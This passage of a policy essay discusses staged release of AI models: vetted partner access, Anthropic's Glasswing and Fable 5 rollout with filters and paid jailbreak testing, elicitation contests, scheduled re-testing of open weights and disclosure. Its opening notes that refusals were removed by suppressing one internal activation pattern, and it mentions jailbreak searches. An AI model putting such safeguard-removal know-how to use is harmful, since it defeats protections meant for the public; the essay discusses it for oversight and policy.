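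Some methods also require direct access to the model's internals. Thinking Machines notes that researchers learned how shallow refusals are only because they could study open weights. One group removed refusals by suppressing a single pattern in a model's internal activity. A company that monitored only how customers used its hosted models could have missed that whole class of attack. Thinking Machines therefore proposes giving vetted safety researchers full access to a model's internals before the weights are released to the public.

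### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

Anthropic's releases in 2026 are the clearest recent example of moving from vetted partners to the public. In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to organisations that maintain important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists partners such as Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, along with more than 40 other organisations, and promises up to $100 million in free use. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced about 150 further partners, reports that the bottleneck had become checking, reporting and fixing flaws rather than finding them.

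On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use. It gave Glasswing partners the same underlying model, with some safeguards lifted, under the name Claude Mythos 5. When Fable 5's filters detect a request about hacking, biology, chemistry or copying the model's abilities into another model, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic also keeps all traffic for 30 days to spot attacks spread over many requests.

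Outsiders found no universal jailbreak, meaning a method that reliably gets past the filters, in more than 1,000 hours of paid testing, but AISI made progress towards one in a brief test. These results apply only to the hosted model, not to the weights run without the filters.

A week before the launch, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release. It may have finished them in that week, but outsiders could not tell what evidence it used to decide they were strong enough. The two stages also used different models. The partners worked with Mythos Preview for the first two months, so their experience is evidence about Fable 5 only if the newer model behaves similarly.

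Soon after the launch, a US government directive forced Anthropic to suspend both new models, and the company later restored them. It could do both because it still held the weights.

### Other staged releases and proposals

In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, a text generator, in stages by size. It published the smallest version in February and held back the larger ones for fear that people would use them to mass-produce deceptive text. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the largest in November. Each version had its own weights, so experience with the smaller ones was weak evidence of what people could get out of the largest. Two researchers published a replica of the largest version in August, more than two months before OpenAI released the original.

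Thinking Machines proposes to give a limited group of users access first, then open monitored access to the public, and publish the weights only if the evidence supports it. Hosted fine-tuning can be an intermediate step. The company has not yet decided what evidence should justify each step or what should stop the process. Without such rules, a developer under commercial pressure can always decide that the evidence is good enough. DeepSeek's three-tier policy also provides for staged release.

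In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose keeping most models open but restricting those that pass a danger threshold and still have clear scientific value. Qualified researchers could download the weights after a credential check, as they do with genetic databases. Others could use these models in a sandbox, a controlled environment that never exposes the raw weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier.

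For a model near a threshold, a sandbox is much safer than vetted downloads, because one dishonest or careless recipient is enough to turn a vetted download into an open release. Özcan and colleagues cite UK Biobank as a model for vetted downloads, but its data were on sale nine months after they wrote. Meta tried vetted downloads with its first Llama model in 2023, and someone posted the weights publicly about a week after the announcement.

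A staged release can also include early access for governments. According to the legal publication Lawfare, a US executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. That is at most about 21 working days, just over the 20 that the EU's code considers appropriate for most tests.

### Paying outsiders to search

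Developers already pay people to find jailbreaks, as Anthropic did for Fable 5. An elicitation contest would pay them for getting higher scores out of a model. Palisade's hacking contests came close to this, but the teams used different models. To measure growth in what people can extract from one model, organisers would need to do four things:

1. Give every team the same weights, or the same hosted fine-tuning service if the weights are still private.
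2. Fix the token budget and keep the final tasks secret.
3. Pay for each improvement on the developer's own score.
4. Record every method the teams tried, including the failures.

The difference between the developer's score and the best team's score would then give the developer a minimum estimate of the elicitation gap before it decides whether to release the model.

The records would also help estimate how much is left to find. Suppose 20 teams each bring one main method, and six of those methods appear only once. The chance that another team would bring a method nobody had used is roughly 6/20, or 30%. Ecologists use the same estimate to judge how much a survey has missed, because if many species turned up only once, there are probably more to find. A new method may not be better, and the estimate misleads if every team started from the same public scaffold. It also can't account for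 tools that don't exist yet, so the contest would have to run again after release.

Contests carry their own risk, because a winning method could help attackers. In hacking contests, organisers could keep the methods confidential until defenders had used them. In biology contests, they would have to use harmless stand-in tasks and vet the entrants, which would make the search smaller and the result less reliable.

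### Re-testing on a schedule

Re-tests of released weights are only useful as a warning if they come early enough for defenders to act. The developer therefore needs a warning line below the capability threshold:

$$L = \frac{T}{2^{(p + d)/m}}$$

*T* is the threshold, *p* is the number of months defenders need to prepare, *d* is the number of months between tests, and *m* is how long outsiders take to double what they can get out of the weights. The gap between tests matters because a model can score just below the threshold and then improve unnoticed until the next test.

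Suppose the threshold is 40 hours on hacking tasks, defenders need nine months, tests come every six months, and extracted ability doubles every six months. The warning line is then 40 / 2^2.5, or about 7 hours. Monthly testing would raise it to nearly 13 hours. The model in the earlier example, which had a 14-hour horizon once testers allowed for a realistic token budget, would exceed both lines on the day of its release.

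Nobody has measured *m* for any set of open weights, so the six-month figure here is invented. Ability may also jump when someone publishes a new method, and then even monthly tests would give no warning. Testers can reduce that risk by repeating the test whenever an important new method appears, as well as on fixed dates.

A developer has little commercial reason to look for problems in a model it can no longer change. A government institute or an independent group could look instead, since anyone can download the weights. After its own failure, UK Biobank decided to commission outside research on re-identification that accounts for future technology, particularly new AI models. A comparable study of released weights would need regular funding, because one report would soon be out of date.

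### When a re-test fails

If a released model crosses the risk threshold, its developer can't do what UK Biobank is doing with its old downloads. UK Biobank knows which researchers have copies and has signed contracts with them, whereas most people who download open weights are anonymous. Hosting companies can stop offering the model, but most of the remaining options are measures outside the model itself.

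When testing after release reveals a dangerous capability, the most urgent step is to warn the people who would have to defend against it. For a hacking model, testers can tell software makers which kinds of flaw it now finds and give them the scaffold, so that they can search their own code before attackers do. Software makers can also run the scaffold on stronger closed models, which should find more flaws. For a biological risk, testers would warn health agencies and companies that make custom DNA.

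Publishing the result at once would also tell attackers where to look. Security researchers avoid this by reporting a flaw privately and publishing it after a deadline. *Thoughts on open source AI* proposes doing the same for the capabilities of open models, and cites as a precedent a 90-day deadline for replacing an outdated cryptographic standard. Ninety days may be enough for browsers, which update automatically, but not for old hospital equipment. Attackers may also find the method themselves in the meantime.

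The developer can also hold back the model's successor. Closely related models often share training data and design, so a method that worked on the old weights will probably work on the new ones, and the developer can try it before deciding whether to release them. This may be the greatest practical benefit of re-testing, because it improves a decision the developer can still change.

### What staging costs

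A slow vetting process can cancel the benefit of early access. Census-style approval takes up to 24 weeks, about five and a half months. AISI estimated that open models are four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking. A defender who waited that long for a closed model might receive it just as attackers were downloading an open one of similar ability. Thinking Machines recognises the problem and wants the stages to move quickly.

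Early access also favours well-connected organisations. Glasswing had about 200 partners after its expansion, while Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will need such tools. A company that picks its own partners can favour its customers or exclude its critics. One possible remedy, from the geneticists' debate of 2009, is a single permit that would identify genuine researchers to every participating database and be revoked if they broke the rules. An independent body could issue a similar permit for AI models. Defenders would then not have to apply to each developer separately, and companies would have less control over who gets access. But the geneticists' permit required proof of a researcher's institutional status, and a similar rule for AI models would exclude people who maintain important software on their own.

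Theft is a more serious weakness, because anyone who steals the weights skips every remaining stage. Fortune (2026) reported that Mythos Preview soon had unauthorised users, including one who worked for a contractor, even though Anthropic had restricted the model because of its hacking ability. They reached the hosted model, not its weights, so Anthropic could still shut them out. Each new partner adds accounts that someone can misuse, so a developer widening access has to improve its security at the same time.

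Rivals may also publish the weights of comparable models before a careful developer finishes its staged release. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards. Moonshot published Kimi K3's full weights in July, a day ahead of schedule. The Jamestown Foundation reports that Beijing may introduce tiered rules for open-weight models, but that it also supports such models as a hedge against American export bans on computing.

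If a rival is likely to publish similar weights in six months, a year of staged access mostly drives the developer's users away. A shorter delay is still useful, because attackers won't be able to use the rival's model to exploit flaws that defenders fix before it is published.
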